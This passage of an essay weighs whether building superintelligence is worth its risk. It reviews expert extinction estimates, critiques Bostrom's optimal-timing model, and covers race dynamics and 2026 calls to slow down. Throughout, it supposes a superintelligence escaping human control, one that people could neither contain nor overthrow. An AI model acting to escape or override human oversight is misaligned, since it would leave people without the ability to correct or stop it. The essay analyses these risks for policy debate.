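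With so few replies, the result could differ considerably from what the whole field thinks. If only 30 per cent of the people who didn't reply would put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 32 per cent instead of 51. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also object to how the survey frames its questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

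The wording does matter for other questions in the survey. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. The organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap. They also think the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey drew on.

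Individual researchers disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent (LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Yampolskiy). More recent figures appear in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave his own estimate in a *Time* essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

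| Researcher | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills everyone within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone within a decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than people, with no date given | About 50% |
| Max Tegmark | People lose control within a few decades, if nobody restrains the race | Far above 50% |
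| Marcus Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Some of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46 per cent, which was the probability he gave in a 2023 post that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and people could quote either number as his estimate of "doom". His concern has since become more urgent. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

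Broader definitions of catastrophe produce higher risk estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel counted any loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much. IDM contrasts this with an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent.

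The estimate also depends on who is asked. Respondents at the Harvard event, who had chosen to attend a discussion of AI and extinction, gave a median answer of about 50 per cent. AI researchers' median answer to nearly the same question was 5 per cent.

Even people who agree on the question have no past cases to check their answers against. Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The figures show that many informed people take it seriously, but they aren't enough to decide whether to build. If *C* is nine times *G*, the researchers' median is exactly at the break-even limit. The case for waiting is less sensitive to the estimate. With the same ratio, halving a 2 per cent risk would still be worth a tenth of *G*, and halving a 50 per cent risk would be worth two and a half times *G*.

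### The deaths that waiting would allow

Delaying superintelligence could result in many deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses this figure to argue that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

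He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Success therefore gains 1,360 years and a catastrophe loses 40, so the break-even limit is

1,360/(1,360 + 40) ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 20/(20 + 40), or about 33 per cent. Either limit is far above what most researchers expect, although Yudkowsky's estimate could exceed both.

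Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The table gives some of the waiting times he calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* before adding refinements such as giving less weight to later years of life.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
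| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. If research achieves nothing, waiting doesn't help, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The plan depends on being able to contain and test the finished system, which premise 4 puts in doubt.

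The short waits also depend on a questionable assumption about mortality. In his model, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate with it, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. With the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives about 19 per cent, and a 20 per cent risk falls that far in eight months.

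But a death rate of 2.5 per cent would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number he cites. The real rate is about 0.76 per cent, because most people alive today are not yet old. Under the formula, that rate means launching when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, which takes 11 years. Because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, the best wait would be somewhat shorter than that, but still much longer than eight months.

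Different people would also choose different dates. With the same 20 per cent risk and the same progress, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch immediately for someone with ten years to live, but to wait more than five years for someone with 70. Nobody could get consent from everyone on Earth, as a surgeon can from a patient. When a reader raised this problem, Bostrom answered that his analysis can inform a choice regardless of who ought to make it. That is true, but it means the surgery comparison can't justify a company making the choice for everyone.

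### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Bostrom left them out of his calculations, and one reader compared this to advising a person who doesn't care whether he kills others while trying to survive. The reader added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethics, but thinks it may be part of a reasonable one.

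Including future people changes the answer dramatically. Suppose that the only goal is for humanity to survive, and that other dangers would cause extinction with probability *h* each year until a safe superintelligence removed them. It is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to

*h*/(*h* + *r*).

If *h*, the annual risk from other dangers, is 0.1 per cent and safety research reduces the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the AI risk falls to just under 1 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that would take 29 years, not eight months. If the other dangers were ten times greater, they should wait about eight years.

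These values of *h* are only illustrative, but they show why the two approaches disagree. A person who dies next year loses their whole future, while humanity can survive that death and still have a long one. In a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom himself calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Few people would accept such a delay if it meant letting everyone they know die, but most would also give some weight to their grandchildren's lives.

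Counting future people doesn't always rule out taking a risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) argues that an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, because waiting is dangerous too. Binder also warns that it would be rational for selfish people who want to survive to accept larger risks. Better safety techniques could then encourage them to launch AGI sooner, which might cancel some of the safety benefit.

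In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's final recommendation is more cautious than that suggests. He wants a pause before deployment and doesn't claim to support any particular policy. But the 97 per cent figure is easy to quote without those qualifications.

### Refusing or waiting

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the classic case for refusing the risk in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), an essay he wrote for *Wired* after a conversation with Kurzweil alarmed him. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because they could copy themselves and small groups could build them without rare materials. He thought people should give up the most dangerous research, and pointed out that the United States had renounced biological weapons.

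The precedent is only partly encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Generals hardly wanted these weapons, so giving them up was easier than giving up a possible cure for ageing would be. But Carlsmith notes that advanced AI requires large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, so governments may find AI development easier to monitor than a biology laboratory.

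In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton signed it, according to CBS News. Unlike Joy, the signatories ask for a conditional delay, so an optimist who thinks the risk will fall could agree with them. But the statement sets no time limit, and if scientists never agreed, people would lose all of *G*. Bostrom likewise fears that a temporary pause could become permanent.

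The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people should refuse to take the risk even if the AI would be friendly. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which you are unfree if somebody can interfere in your choices whenever they like, even if they never do. On this view, a slave with a kind owner is still unfree. Sparrow argues that a superintelligence able to override people would dominate them in the same way, however well it treated them, and that they would depend on its goodwill, as pets depend on their owner's.

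An obvious answer is that the AI would interfere only when people wanted it to. Sparrow replies that people can control a government because they can ultimately overthrow it, and they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. His argument therefore relies on premises 2 and 4 but not on premise 3.

Sparrow's objection applies to *G* in the break-even rule. If living under a kind master would be worse than never building superintelligence, *G* is negative and no risk is low enough. That conclusion seems too strong for somebody dying of cancer, who might gladly trade some freedom for a cure. But the loss of freedom still reduces *G*, and Bostrom's count of life-years leaves it out. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would solve the problem of survival but not the loss of freedom.

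### Whether a rival would build it anyway

People who doubt that the risk is worth taking often add that refusing would be pointless, because somebody else would build superintelligence anyway. If so, the break-even rule makes the wrong comparison, because a world without superintelligence isn't the alternative to building it.

Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if your rival does. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a world led by your country 10, a world led by your rival 4, and a shared world 7. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives your average result.

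| | Your rival rushes | Your rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| You go slowly | 1.6 | 6.3 |

You do better by rushing if your rival rushes, but not if your rival goes slowly, because then winning isn't worth an extra 40 per cent chance of extinction. Carlsmith's example is therefore closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag if they cooperate, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave. It is not a prisoner's dilemma like the one Salib and Goldstein describe.

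With these numbers, going slowly is better for you if you think the chance that your rival will rush is below about 43 per cent. Inspections could lower that chance, while announcing that the rival is certain to cheat could persuade both sides to race. But if you valued a world led by your country more than 1.8 times as much as a shared one, rushing would be better for you whatever your rival did. Carlsmith adds that a government which doesn't believe in the danger may also rush regardless.

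In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race say that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. A machine able to defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it against their own democracy.

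This is a good reply to someone who supports a race because of the military advantage, but a weaker one to someone who expects AI to strengthen a country gradually, as electricity did. The proposed alternative, a treaty with inspections, would also have to work before either side was close to finishing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from 2025, says halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

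Each side in a race may also believe that it would build a safer AI than its rival. At most one can be right, and hurrying makes it more likely that neither AI will be safe.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face made slowing down a mainstream proposal. Early in September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused his former employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that Altman then told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing the company's pace. In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

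The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right". But Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. Neither company undertook to go more slowly if the others didn't, which is what Carlsmith's example would lead us to expect from companies that don't trust their rivals. (Both had already paused some of their work after particular incidents.)

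Some politicians want to go further. CBS News reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. According to ETV Bharat, he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump opposed the idea more firmly, and the Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Two agreements made that month don't require anyone to slow down. On the same day as the AP report, Trump and six technology companies signed what NDTV Profit described as a voluntary and legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, Axios reported, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence.

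NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presents the race between the United States and China as the main obstacle to slowing AI development. It cites a poll in which 65 per cent of Americans said that US companies should pace their work even if China didn't agree to do the same. This suggests that a government could slow development without losing most voters.

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. But Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or let chips and algorithms accumulate until progress resumed with a dangerous jump. These risks are reasons to want inspections and a clear condition for restarting, which the voluntary promises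 of 2026 don't provide.
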